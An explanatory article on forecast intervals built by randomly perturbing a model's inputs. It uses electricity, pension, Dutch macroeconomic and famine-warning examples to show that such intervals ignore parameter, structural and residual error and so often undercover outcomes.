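# Forecast intervals made by perturbing a model's inputs, and what they miss when the perturbations are chosen by hand

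## Forecasting models and the errors they can make

A perturbation interval is the range of forecasts a model produces when a forecaster runs it repeatedly, changing the inputs at random each time. Analysts in medicine, economics and engineering use these intervals to show how far off a forecast might be. The width depends on the size of the random changes, which the forecaster often chooses by judgement. How much to trust the interval depends on what errors the model can make and how many of them input changes can imitate.

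A forecasting model is a rule that turns quantities someone knows or guesses today into an estimate of a quantity nobody knows yet. It can be written as y = f(x, θ), where y is the forecast, x is the inputs a forecaster feeds into the model, and θ (theta) is the parameters, the numbers inside the model. The model's structure, f, is the choice of which variables it contains and what kind of equation links them to y.

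In July 2026, for example, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expected the country to use 4,399 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2027, up from 4,195 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). Such forecasts come from sets of fairly simple equations. For homes, the agency's analysts estimate average use per customer in each region from five inputs, according to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook Retail Electricity Sales Module* (2023): the electricity price, the consumer price index, disposable income, cooling degree days and heating degree days. Cooling degree days measure how far a day's average temperature is above 65°F, so a day averaging 75°F counts as ten. Heating degree days measure how far it is below 65°F. The structure is a linear regression, an equation that multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds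 up the results. The coefficients are the parameters, and the analysts estimate them from past data.

A cut-down version with invented numbers is easier to follow. Suppose a household's use in a summer month, in kilowatt-hours, is

y = 640 + 1.2 × (cooling degree days) − 5 × (price in cents per kilowatt-hour).

With 300 cooling degree days and a price of 18 cents, the forecast is 640 + 360 − 90 = 910.

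### Where error enters

Errors in a model's inputs are the easiest to see. In spring nobody knows how hot July will be. If July brings 350 cooling degree days, the household uses 970 kilowatt-hours, 60 more than forecast, even if the equation is perfect. Real forecasts also depend on weather assumptions. In the November 2026 edition of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), EIA expected growth in electricity generation to slow from 2.7% in 2026 to 1.2% in 2027, partly because it assumed a milder summer. When EIA changed how it forecasts weather in May 2023, its forecast of cooling degree days in 2024 rose by 12%, Fuels Market News (2023) reported. A 12% increase in cooling degree days would add about 43 kilowatt-hours to the household's forecast.

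The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the main Australian electricity market, reviews the accuracy of its forecasts each year. Its *Forecast Accuracy Report* (2024) lists several wrong inputs for the year to June 2024. AEMO had assumed economic growth of 3.1%, but the economy grew by 1.0%. It had also overestimated electricity use by large industrial sites by 4.8%, in part because an aluminium smelter in Victoria kept running at a low rate that AEMO had not been told about.

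Parameters can be wrong even when every input is right. If the true effect of heat in the household equation is 1.4 per degree day rather than 1.2, a July with exactly 300 degree days also produces 970 kilowatt-hours. Past data sometimes give only a rough estimate of a parameter. EIA analysts expect a higher price to reduce commercial electricity use, but in most of their regional models the estimated price effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. AEMO had assumed that New South Wales would lose 2.40% of its electricity in transmission, but the later estimate was 2.82%. Network losses were the largest error it could identify in that state's forecast. Chatfield (1998) points out in *Prediction Intervals* that parameter error shrinks as the data grow and usually matters less than error in the model's form, though it can be more than trivial with fewer than about 50 observations.

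A model has a structural error when its equation omits a variable or links variables wrongly. The household equation omits humidity, which makes air conditioners work harder. AEMO's own heating and cooling models relied on temperature, and after a very humid summer its forecast for Queensland was 6.1% too low. Its analysts suspect humidity as one cause, alongside an unexpected rise in business connections. The American model for commercial buildings, as EIA documented it in 2023, had six inputs, none of which measured data centres. The agency now names data centres as a main reason for rising demand. Analysts could correct the model's output by hand, using "add factors". Adding the missing variable is the more obvious fix, but it can introduce other errors. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (Saltelli, 2017) describes O'Neill's conjecture that a model that is too simple errs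 by omission, while one that is too elaborate errs because it has so many parameters to estimate. Chatfield (1995), in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, judged that uncertainty about the model was likely to be more serious than the kinds of uncertainty that statisticians had studied much more.

Residual noise is the variation that remains even when a model's inputs, parameters and structure are all correct. In electricity use, it can come from a family going on holiday, another buying a freezer, or a storm cutting the power for a week. EIA analysts can give a past hurricane its own term in the regression so that the unusual month does not distort the other coefficients, but they cannot do this for a future hurricane.

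The size of a forecast error does not show what caused it. In the household example, a hot July and a wrong coefficient produce the same 60 kilowatt-hour error. The historian Naomi Oreskes, whom Saltelli cites, describes this as a general difficulty for models, since a prediction may fail because of the theory, the data, the boundaries of the system or the algorithm. Errors can also cancel. AEMO forecast 173,925 gigawatt-hours for 2023–24 and the market used 177,560, so the forecast was 2.0% too low. The errors that AEMO could measure would together have made it about 1.5% too high, but an unexplained gap of 3.3% in the other direction more than offset them. AEMO calls that gap a residual. It includes the effects of humidity, the switch from gas to electricity and anything else the models miss, so it is not pure noise.

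### Intervals and coverage

A point forecast is a single number, such as 4,399 billion kilowatt-hours, and doesn't show how much it may change. In January 2026, EIA expected electricity use to grow by 1% that year, but the July figures implied growth of 1.8%.

Forecasters describe the size of errors with the standard deviation, the typical distance of a set of numbers from their average. From 2019 to 2023, AEMO's one-year-ahead forecasts for the whole market missed by 0.4%, −1.3%, −5.0%, 1.4% and −2.0%, where a minus sign means the forecast was too low. The average is −1.3%. Squaring each distance from that average, taking the mean of the squares and then the square root gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points.

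In a set of values, 5% lie below the 5th percentile and 95% below the 95th, so the middle 90% lie between the two. If errors follow the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve, the standard deviation determines how far each percentile lies from the centre. According to the textbook chapter *Prediction intervals*, 50% of values fall within 0.67 standard deviations of the centre, 90% within 1.64 and 95% within 1.96. Real errors may not follow this curve, and large ones are often more common than it implies.

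A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the actual outcome with a stated probability. If errors in the 2027 forecast are normal, centred on zero and have a standard deviation of 100 billion kilowatt-hours (an invented figure), the 90% interval is 4,399 ± 164 billion kilowatt-hours, or 4,235 to 4,563. Chatfield distinguishes this from a "confidence interval", which usually means a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the heat coefficient in the household equation.

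Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Over many forecasts, 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes. AEMO's forecast errors by region provide a small sample for calculating coverage. Suppose each forecast had come with a 90% interval of ±3%, which AEMO did not use.

| Year of forecast | New South Wales | Queensland | South Australia | Tasmania | Victoria | Inside ±3% |
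|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 5 of 5 |
| 2020 | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.3 | 2.4 | −1.7 | 5 of 5 |
| 2021 | −3.9 | −5.2 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −8.4 | 2 of 5 |
| 2022 | −1.7 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 3 of 5 |
| 2023 | −1.3 | −6.1 | 2.0 | 3.7 | −0.5 | 3 of 5 |

The numbers are errors in per cent, and the 2021 row uses the original forecast, which AEMO later revised. Eighteen of the 25 outcomes fall inside the ±3% interval, so its coverage is 72%. A sound 90% interval would have missed two or three outcomes, but this one missed seven. To catch 23 of the 25, the forecaster would have needed an interval of about ±6%, twice as wide. If the misses were independent, a sound interval would do this badly about once in a hundred tries. The evidence is weaker than that because the regions share an economy and some of their weather, so the misses are not quite independent. All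 ten outcomes in the first two rows fell inside the interval, so those forecasts did not show that it was too narrow.

Forecast intervals are usually too narrow, and not just for electricity. The statistician Rob Hyndman reported in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (Hyndsight, 2014) that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a common family of forecasting models, contained only 71% to 87% of outcomes. He attributes this to the usual calculation, which counts the random error term but ignores error in the parameters, in the choice of model and in the assumption that the future will behave like the past.

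### Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis

People may vary a model's inputs to learn how uncertain its prediction is or which uncertain inputs are responsible. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, call the first uncertainty analysis and the second sensitivity analysis.

Suppose the economy and the weather are the only uncertain inputs to the 2027 forecast. Uncertainty about the economy alone would give the forecast a standard deviation of 80 billion kilowatt-hours, and uncertainty about the weather alone would give it 60 billion. If the two inputs vary independently and their effects add, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add: 6,400 + 3,600 = 10,000. The combined standard deviation is therefore 100 billion kilowatt-hours, and the 90% interval is ±164 billion. This calculation is an uncertainty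 analysis, and the interval it produces is a perturbation interval.

A sensitivity analysis divides the 10,000 among the inputs. A standard measure is the first-order index,

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y),

where E[y | xᵢ] is the average forecast when input i stays at one value and the others vary. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of that input. Here it is 0.64 for the economy and 0.36 for the weather. Better knowledge of the economy is thus worth more: perfect knowledge of it would cut the standard deviation from 100 to 60, whereas perfect knowledge of the weather would cut it only to 80.

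The same set of model runs can serve for both uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis, which is one reason people confuse the two. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers found by searching for "sensitivity analysis", and 24 of them contained only an uncertainty analysis. Economists often call uncertainty analysis "sensitivity analysis", and the reviewers suggest this may be because of an influential paper by the econometrician Edward Leamer, "Sensitivity analysis would help". About a third of the papers varied one input at a time and held the others fixed. In the example, this would give ranges of ±131 for the economy and ±98 for the weather, both narrower than the ±164 that a planner needs.

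### Why forecasters perturb inputs

The best check on an interval is a count like the one in the table, but many forecasters have few or no past errors to count. A national yearly forecast adds only one error a year, and a model built last month has no record. Comparing several models would expose some structural errors, but most forecasters have just one model, and someone would have to build the others.

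Formulas are not always available either. Chatfield notes that they exist for regressions and several kinds of time-series model, but not for some systems of non-linear equations or for forecasts that analysts adjust by hand, as EIA's analysts do. But a forecaster can change a model's inputs without altering the model, and a computer can run the household equation ten thousand times in well under a second. Saltelli and colleagues found that random sampling of inputs dominated the uncertainty analyses they reviewed, and they think this is probably because researchers find it intuitive and accessible.

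Some agencies make a single such change and call it a scenario. For a high-demand case in early 2026, EIA analysts set growth 50% above their baseline in regions with many new data centres and one percentage point above it elsewhere. Such scenarios have no probability attached. AEMO assigns probabilities to weather and generator outages, but uses scenarios for economic growth, population and the uptake of new technology, because its forecasters hold that no probability distribution can be established for them. A forecaster who perturbs these inputs to make an interval still has to supply a distribution for them.

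A forecast interval can be badly wrong if the range supplied for an input is wrong. Modellers of the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada assumed that water travelled down through the rock at between 0.01 and 1 millimetre a year. Saltelli recounts that traces of chlorine-36 from nuclear weapons tests implied a rate of about 3,000 millimetres a year. No number of runs within the assumed range would have tested a rate close to that.

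## How an interval is computed by perturbing inputs

The simplest way to perturb a model is to change one input by a fixed percentage, often 10%, hold the others constant and see how far the forecast moves. The household equation gives 910 kilowatt-hours for 300 cooling degree days and a price of 18 cents. Each degree day adds 1.2 kilowatt-hours to the forecast and each cent subtracts 5. Changing the degree days by 10% in either direction moves the forecast by 36, so the interval runs from 874 to 946. Changing the price by 10% moves the forecast by only 9.

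Changing each input by 10% shows which has more effect per percentage point, but the 10% doesn't reflect how much either input varies in practice. A summer can easily be 20% hotter than expected, while a household on a fixed tariff knows its price almost exactly. It is better to vary each input over its own plausible range.

The trustees of Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance (OASDI), the US public pension and disability programme, vary the inputs to their forecast every year. Their best estimate is that the programme's reserves will run out in 2034, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026). They estimate the 75-year balance, which is roughly income minus cost as a share of the wages the programme taxes, at −4.42%. The Social Security Administration calculates that the balance falls to −5.23% if women have 1.40 children on average instead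 of the assumed 1.75, and rises to −3.67% if they have 2.10. Changing the assumed growth in real wages has a larger effect, taking the balance to −5.61% if growth is slow and −3.27% if it is fast.

The trustees vary nine assumptions one at a time, each in both directions, and the reserves still run out in 2034 in 17 of the 18 runs. In the other run, with fast wage growth, they run out in 2035. Someone who saw only these runs might think the date was almost certain.

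### Low and high scenarios

The results are very different when the trustees change all the assumptions together, along with the unemployment rate. In their low-cost scenario, people have more children, wages grow faster, death rates fall more slowly and fewer workers become disabled. The reserves then last until 2048. In the high-cost scenario, these assumptions all move the other way and the reserves run out in 2032. No single favourable change made the reserves last past 2035, but the combination adds 14 years to the best estimate.

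Scenarios are easy to explain and need only two extra runs of the model, but, like EIA's high-demand case, they come without a probability. The trustees think costs are unlikely to be as extreme as in either scenario, but their method isn't designed to estimate how unlikely.

The household equation shows why such ranges tend to be wide. Suppose the high scenario has 350 degree days and a price of 15 cents, and the low scenario has 250 degree days and a price of 21 cents. The forecasts are 985 and 835, or 910 ± 75, with heat contributing 60 of the 75 and price contributing 15. The scenarios add the two effects in full, as if hot summers always came with cheap electricity. If the two inputs are unrelated, one will often raise the forecast while the other lowers it.

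### Monte Carlo propagation

Monte Carlo propagation varies the inputs at random, so their effects sometimes add and sometimes cancel. Helton and Davis (2002) describe the general method in *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty*. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution, which lists its possible values and how likely each one is. The forecaster then works out the resulting distribution of forecasts from the model y = f(x), where x is the inputs and y is the forecast. Helton and Davis treat the input distributions as degrees of belief about where the right values lie, and say analysts often get them by asking experts.

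With the household equation, the steps are:

1. Choose a distribution for each input. Suppose degree days are normal with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 30, and the price is normal with a mean of 18 cents and a standard deviation of 2.
2. Draw one value of each input at random, for example 324 degree days and 15.6 cents.
3. Run the model on those values. Here it gives 951 kilowatt-hours.
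4. Go back to step 2 and repeat, perhaps 2,000 times. The next draw might be 255 degree days and 19 cents, which gives 851.
5. Sort the forecasts and read off two percentiles. With 2,000 forecasts, the 5th percentile is about the 100th smallest and the 95th is about the 100th largest.

The result is an interval of roughly 849 to 971. It is a 90% interval only in the sense that it contains 90% of the simulated forecasts.

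More draws locate the two ends of the interval more precisely. With 2,000 draws, about 100 forecasts should fall below the true 5th percentile, but chance typically moves that count by about 10. The reported lower end therefore usually lies between the true 4th and 6th percentiles, a difference of three or four kilowatt-hours in this example. Making 200,000 draws would shrink that error but would not narrow the interval, because its width comes from the standard deviations of 30 and 2 chosen in step 1.

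Some models take hours to run, so 2,000 draws would take too long. Latin hypercube sampling, the main subject of Helton and Davis's report, reduces the number needed. To make 100 runs, the analyst cuts each input's distribution into 100 slices of equal probability, draws one value from every slice and pairs the values of different inputs at random. This ensures that the runs sample every part of each input's range. Analysts of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste store in New Mexico, used three sets of 100 runs to cover 57 uncertain quantities in their 1996 assessment.

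Ordinary forecasting models run fast enough for plain random draws. In *Forecast Uncertainty and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sugiyama (2007) recommended this technique to people who build regressions, arguing that it can give more realistic prediction intervals than the theoretical ones in textbooks and software.

The Social Security trustees also use Monte Carlo propagation, with 5,000 simulations. For each variable, their actuaries fit an equation to between about 25 and more than 100 years of data, and they base the size of the random changes on how much that variable moved in the past rather than choosing it by hand. In 95% of the simulations, the reserves run out between 2032 and 2039. The range from the scenarios extended to 2048. The Social Security Administration explains that its simulated range tends to be narrower because high values of some variables offset low values of others.

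But the simulated range extends beyond the scenarios for the debt that the programme would need, once its reserves are gone, to keep paying full benefits. The trustees measure this debt relative to the programme's yearly cost. In the high-cost scenario they assume low interest rates, which slow the growth of the debt and make the bad case look milder. In the simulations interest rates vary more or less independently, so some runs combine high costs with high interest. The range from a pair of scenarios therefore depends on which assumptions the forecaster moves together, and it may leave out the worst combination.

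### The variance formula

A forecaster whose model is close to a straight line can skip the simulation and use a formula:

Var(y) ≈ Σ bᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ bᵢbⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

Var(y) is the variance of the forecast y. σᵢ is the perturbation scale of input i, the standard deviation of the random changes to it. bᵢ is the sensitivity of the forecast to that input, which is how much y changes when input i rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. ρᵢⱼ (rho) is the correlation between the changes to inputs i and j. It runs from −1, when they always move in opposite directions, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they always move together. The first sum has one term for each input, and the second has one for each pair of inputs.

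The formula comes from treating the model as linear near the starting values. If the inputs change by Δx₁, Δx₂ and so on, the forecast changes by about b₁Δx₁ + b₂Δx₂ + … Squaring this gives a squared term for each input and a cross term for each pair. Over many random changes, (Δxᵢ)² averages σᵢ² and ΔxᵢΔxⱼ averages ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ.

For the household, b is 1.2 for degree days and −5 for the price. When the changes are independent, the second sum is zero, so the variance is (1.2 × 30)² + (5 × 2)² = 1,296 + 100 = 1,396. The standard deviation is 37.4 and the 90% interval is 910 ± 61, or 849 to 971 as before. If hot summers pushed prices up, the second sum would be negative, because b is positive for degree days and negative for the price, and the interval would be narrower.

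The household equation is linear, so the formula is exact. For a curved model, the formula becomes less accurate as the perturbations get larger. It also gives only a standard deviation, and converting that to percentiles requires assuming a distribution, such as the normal distribution, which gives the factor of 1.64. Monte Carlo propagation works without assuming that the model is linear or that the results follow a particular distribution. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which writes the international guidance on measurement uncertainty, calls the two methods "the law of propagation of uncertainty" and "propagation of distributions" (JCGM, 2023). Its supplement on the Monte Carlo method, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), applies to models with any number of inputs.

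*Monte Carlo Tests of Conclusion Robustness* (Phillips, 1976), an early forecasting study, tested the formula against simulation using SARUM, a model of the world economy built by a research unit in Britain's Department of the Environment. The model divided the world into rich, middle and poor groups of countries, each with 13 industries. Phillips picked 12 uncertain numbers, only some of them parameters in the strict sense, and for about 700 runs drew their values at random from normal and log-normal distributions (a log-normal quantity can't be negative).

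Some of the distributions came from little more than common sense. Nobody knew how long it took on average to retrain a worker for a new industry, but it could not be less than zero and was surely no more than twenty years. Phillips suggested choosing the distribution so that twenty years was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which leaves about a one in a hundred chance of a longer time. After fifty simulated years, the 90th percentile for consumer goods output was almost ten times the 10th. Phillips thought this range was probably far too pessimistic because the input distributions were too wide. Most of the spread came from the growth rates of productivity and the labour force.

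Phillips tested the formula on 99 runs that varied only six time constants, such as the retraining time, and fitted a straight line to find how each one affected spending per person. The formula gave a variance of 0.536 from the three that mattered, or 0.543 after adding the small part that the line could not explain. The actual variance across the runs was 0.553. The time workers take to move between jobs accounted for 0.524 of it. Phillips pointed out that a modeller who later learns more about that input can put a smaller σ into the formula and get the new variance without running the model again.

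### CERES, a famine warning system

CERES is a famine warning system that began recording public forecasts in March 2026, with a single model and no record of past errors. Every week it estimates how likely each of 43 high-risk countries is to face severe hunger 90 days later. It measures severity on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the standard international scale, which runs from Phase 1 to Phase 5, where Phase 3 is a crisis, Phase 4 an emergency and Phase 5 a famine.

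The forecasts use six kinds of data: rainfall compared with normal, satellite measurements of vegetation, conflict events, the country's IPC classifications, the World Food Programme's surveys of what households eat, and cereal prices. CERES turns these into eight scores. One is a composite of overall stress, five measure stress in a particular area, such as conflict or food prices, and two reflect how far separate warning signs agree.

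The model is a logistic regression in form. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, together with a fixed starting value called the intercept. The total, L, is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 3 mean about 0.95. There are three sets of weights, one for each level of severity:

| Score | Phase 3 or worse | Phase 4 or worse | Famine |
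|---|---|---|---|
| Composite stress | 5.80 | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Current IPC phase | 2.40 | 3.20 | 4.50 |
| Conflict | 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Drought | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Access to food | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| Food prices | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Agreement between signals | 2.20 | 3.10 | 4.00 |
| Number of independent signals | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Intercept | −2.10 | −3.80 | −6.00 |

In an ordinary logistic regression, the weights are those that best fit past outcomes. CERES's developer instead set them by judgement, after reviewing the literature and 87 past records of countries moving between phases. The plan is to estimate them from data once enough forecasts have reached their target dates.

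CERES computes an interval by adding normal noise with σ = 0.15 to each input and recalculating the probability. It repeats this 2,000 times and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. Some weather and ocean forecasters also add normal noise to their inputs, as in *Ensemble Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Sea Surface Temperature Forecasting* (2026).

### A worked region

The developer illustrates the weights with a region in Phase 3, which has a phase score of 0.50. Its composite stress is 0.45 and all its other scores are zero. The log-odds of Phase 3 or worse are

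L = −2.10 + 5.80 × 0.45 + 2.40 × 0.50 = −2.10 + 2.61 + 1.20 = 1.71,

and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1.71)) = 0.85.

The interval for this region is not part of the developer's example, but the variance formula gives it directly. The log-odds are a straight-line function of the scores, so each bᵢ is simply a weight. Suppose that the noise is independent across all eight scores and always has σ = 0.15. The squared weights are

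33.64 + 5.76 + 1.44 + 0.81 + 1.21 + 0.36 + 4.84 + 0.16 = 48.22,

so the standard deviation of the log-odds is 0.15 × √48.22 ≈ 1.04. The 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations from the centre, at 1.71 ± 1.71, or about 0.00 and 3.42. A higher L always means a higher p, so these convert directly into percentiles of the probability: 0.50 and 0.97.

CERES would therefore give this region an 85% chance of crisis, with an interval from 50% to 97%. The composite score contributes 70% of the variance (33.64 of 48.22) because its weight is more than twice any other. The six scores that are zero contribute another 18%, though they add nothing to the forecast itself. Other values of σ, or correlated noise, would give a different interval for the same data.

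The interval extends much further below 0.85 than above it because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less as it approaches 1. The calculation therefore has to use log-odds. Near 0.85, the probability rises by only 0.13 for each unit of log-odds, so applying the variance formula directly to the probability gives a standard deviation of 0.135 and an interval of 0.62 to 1.07, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

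The same steps give intervals for the two more severe outcomes. The region has a 46% chance of Phase 4 or worse, with an interval of 14% to 82%, and a 12% chance of famine, with an interval of 2% to 50%.

These figures assume that CERES does not cut off the noisy scores at 0 and 1. Without a cut-off, a conflict score of zero becomes negative in half the draws, and a negative score has no obvious meaning. If CERES replaced negative scores with zero, noise could only raise the six scores that start at zero. The interval for Phase 3 or worse would then be about 0.62 to 0.98, and its lower end would move much more than its upper end.

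### The sample record for Sudan

The developer also published a sample of the system's output, for Sudan on 3 March 2026. It gives a probability of 0.966 for Phase 3 or worse, with an interval from 0.891 to 0.991. In log-odds, the estimate is 3.35 and the interval runs from 2.10 to 4.70, a width of 2.60.

The variance formula gives a wider interval than the published one. Its width in log-odds depends only on the weights and on σ, so it is the same for every country, at 3.43 (2 × 1.71). For Sudan, this would mean a range of 0.84 to 0.99. The published interval is about a quarter narrower in log-odds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.79 instead of 1.04. Random variation in the 2,000 draws cannot explain the gap, since it typically moves each end by only about 0.05 in log-odds.

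A cut-off at 1 does not seem to explain the width of the published interval. Sudan's composite stress is 0.847, so an upward change of just over one standard deviation would reach the limit. But a cut-off would shorten the upper side of the interval more than the lower side, and the published upper side is slightly longer (1.35 against 1.25). A smaller σ of about 0.11 would produce the right width. Adding the noise earlier, to the separate stress scores before CERES combines them, might also do so, because some of the noise would then average out.

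More likely, the record was not computed with the published weights. The intercept and the composite score give log-odds of −2.10 + 5.80 × 0.847 = 2.81. The record also lists an intensity of 0.94 for conflict. If that is the conflict score, it adds 1.13 and raises the total to 3.94, above the published 3.35. Adding the listed intensities for the IPC phase (0.88) and access to food (0.76) in the same way would raise it to 6.89, a probability of 0.999. None of the weights is negative, so the remaining scores could not lower the total. The record may come from an earlier set of weights, or its numbers may only illustrate the format. The developer does not explain the difference, so the Sudan interval can't confirm or refute the calculation for the worked region.

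## What the interval includes and leaves out

Pedersen (2026), in *CERES*, calls the system's reported range a "90% sensitivity interval". If the input errors have the size, shape and correlation that the forecaster assumed, the model's output on the true inputs has a 90% chance of falling in this range. That output is a reliable forecast of the real outcome only if the model is also right. The range is computed from f(x + δ, θ), where δ is the random change to the inputs x. The parameters θ and the structure f stay the same in all 2,000 runs, so the width of the range does not account for errors in them.

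### Four kinds of interval

Other kinds of interval can look exactly like this one. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that y is a multiple of x plus noise, and estimates from past data that the multiple, or slope, is 2. The measured value of x is 20, so the forecast is 40. The standard deviation is 1 for the measurement error in x, 0.1 for the estimated slope, and 3 for the scatter of outcomes around the line.

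| 90% interval | Range | What it is meant to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation interval | 36.7 to 43.3 | The model's output, given the assumed errors in x |
| Confidence interval | 36.7 to 43.3 | The true average of y when x is exactly 20 |
| Bayesian credible interval | 36.7 to 43.3 | The same average, given the data and a prior belief about the slope |
| Prediction interval | 33.2 to 46.8 | The actual outcome |

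The perturbation and confidence intervals have the same width only because an error of 1 in x and an error of 0.1 in the slope both move the forecast by 2. If many forecasters each collected new data and repeated the calculation, about 90% of their 90% confidence intervals would contain the true average. A credible interval gives the probability that the true average lies inside it, but this probability depends on the prior, which is what the forecaster believed before seeing the data. The credible interval matches the confidence interval here if the prior treats all slopes as equally likely.

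Only the prediction interval is about the outcome. Pedersen warns that CERES's ranges are not "posterior predictive intervals", the Bayesian kind of prediction interval.

### Adding up the errors

Input, parameter, residual and structural errors all contribute to the gap between the outcome y and the forecast ŷ. If the errors are independent and their effects add, so do their variances:

Var(y − ŷ) ≈ V(inputs) + V(parameters) + V(residual) + V(structure)

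In the example, the input contributes (2 × 1)² = 4 to the variance, the slope contributes (20 × 0.1)² = 4 and the residual noise contributes 3² = 9. The structural term is zero because the equation has the right form. The total variance is 17, so the standard deviation is 4.12 and the 90% prediction interval is 40 ± 6.8. Perturbing only the input gives 40 ± 3.3.

The narrower range extends only 0.8 standard deviations of the real error on each side of the centre. With normally distributed errors, it misses about 42% of outcomes instead of 10%, even though the forecaster has the right equation and knows exactly how large the input errors are.

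Coverage is worse for unusually large inputs. If x is 60, the slope error contributes (60 × 0.1)² = 36 to the total variance of 49. The perturbation interval is still ±3.3, because an error of 1 in x moves the forecast by 2 whatever the value of x. The interval now contains only 36% of outcomes.

A structural error would lower coverage further. If the equation at x = 20 also omitted a variable that typically moved y by 3, the total variance would be 26 and coverage would fall to 48%. This term is the hardest to estimate because it requires some knowledge of what the model is missing.

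### The Dutch planning bureau's forecasts

The CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, which forecasts the Dutch economy, has worked out these terms for a large model. *Investigating uncertainty in macroeconomic forecasts by stochastic simulation* (Lanser and Kranendonk, 2008) uses SAFFIER, a model with about 2,600 equations. About 50 of these describe the behaviour of households, firms and other groups, and contain about 300 parameters. Most of the others are rules of thumb or accounting identities.

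They perturbed the starting data because forecasters have to begin with provisional figures, as Statistics Netherlands publishes its final ones 30 months after a year ends. They also perturbed the parameters, the residual terms in the behavioural equations, and the variables that the model takes from outside, such as world trade and import prices. They based most of the sizes of the perturbations on past revisions, forecast errors and regression estimates, and asked experts about parameters that the bureau had fixed by judgement.

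The table gives each source's share of the variance for forecasts one year ahead. The starting data and outside variables are both inputs. The last column gives the coverage that a 90% interval would have if a forecaster perturbed only those inputs, assuming normal errors and no other sources of variance.

| Forecast | Starting data | Outside variables | Parameters | Residuals | Coverage, inputs only |
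|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 10% | 84% | 4% | 2% | 89% |
| GDP | 15% | 73% | 7% | 6% | 88% |
| Investment | 55% | 16% | 25% | 4% | 83% |
| Consumption | 15% | 38% | 33% | 14% | 77% |
| Contractual wages | 18% | 28% | 25% | 29% | 74% |
| Employment | 32% | 4% | 17% | 46% | 68% |

Perturbing only the inputs would capture nearly all of the variance in GDP but miss almost two-thirds of the variance in employment. The same model's intervals can therefore be much more complete for some forecasts than for others.

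Lanser and Kranendonk left out three other sources of uncertainty. They did not vary the form of the equations or the choice of variables in them. They held government policy fixed, because changes in policy are hard to predict and quantify. They also left out the adjustments that the bureau's experts make to the model's results. They wrote that, because of these gaps, their standard errors "do not suffice for a forecast interval interpretation".

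The bureau's past forecast errors support their caution. The simulated standard error for GDP one year ahead was 1.4 percentage points, while the typical past error was 1.6. Four years ahead, the figures were 0.8 and 1.3. For export prices one year ahead, they were 1.6 and 6.4, so a 90% interval based on the simulation would have contained only about a third of outcomes if the errors were normally distributed. The authors attribute the gap for export prices to changes in the economy's use of energy, which made the current model a poor guide to old errors.

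The simulation overstated some errors, giving 1.9 for wages against 1.5 in the record, and 6.1 for investment against 5.5. The bureau's staff add what they know about signed wage contracts and approved building permits to the model by hand. The simulation did not include this information, so omitting a source of judgement can make an interval too wide as well as too narrow.

The four terms are also harder to separate than they appear in the formula. To measure the residuals, the bureau reran the model on past data and recorded the adjustments needed to reproduce what happened. These adjustments reflect wrong equations as well as chance, so the residual term already includes some structural error. Some of their variation may also come from errors in the parameters, which the sum would then count twice.

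Adding variances can fail completely when errors multiply each other. Lanser and Kranendonk give the example z = xy, where x and y are independent and both average zero. If an analyst varies either one while holding the other at zero, z never moves. The two experiments therefore give a total variance of zero, although the true variance is σₓ²σᵧ². When Lanser and Kranendonk varied SAFFIER's parameters and outside variables together, the result differed little from the sum. But the state of the economy mattered, as the outside variables gave GDP a standard error of 1.08 points when the disturbances began in 2011 and 1.50 when they began in 2014.

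### When the forecast is a probability

CPB can compare its intervals with observed growth rates and prices. CERES forecasts the probability of an event, such as the worked region reaching Phase 3, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both values fall outside the worked region's interval of 0.50 to 0.97. The logistic function never quite reaches 0 or 1, so no interval that CERES computes this way can contain an outcome. Its coverage would be 0% even if every probability were perfect.

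Pedersen nevertheless reports that the 90% interval "contained the observed outcome in all four cases" when he ran the model on past crises. CERES put the probability of Phase 3 or worse at 0.961 for Somalia in 2011, 0.934 for South Sudan in 2017, 0.887 for Yemen in 2021 and 0.912 for the Ethiopian region of Tigray in 2022. The paper does not give the intervals, but the published weights and σ = 0.15 would put their upper ends between about 0.98 and 0.99. The statement may mean that each interval lay on the correct side of 0.5, which would be true with those weights but is a much easier test than coverage.

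The outcomes must have been coded as 1, because that reproduces the paper's Brier score of 0.0066. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The four squared errors are 0.0015, 0.0044, 0.0128 and 0.0077, which average 0.0066.

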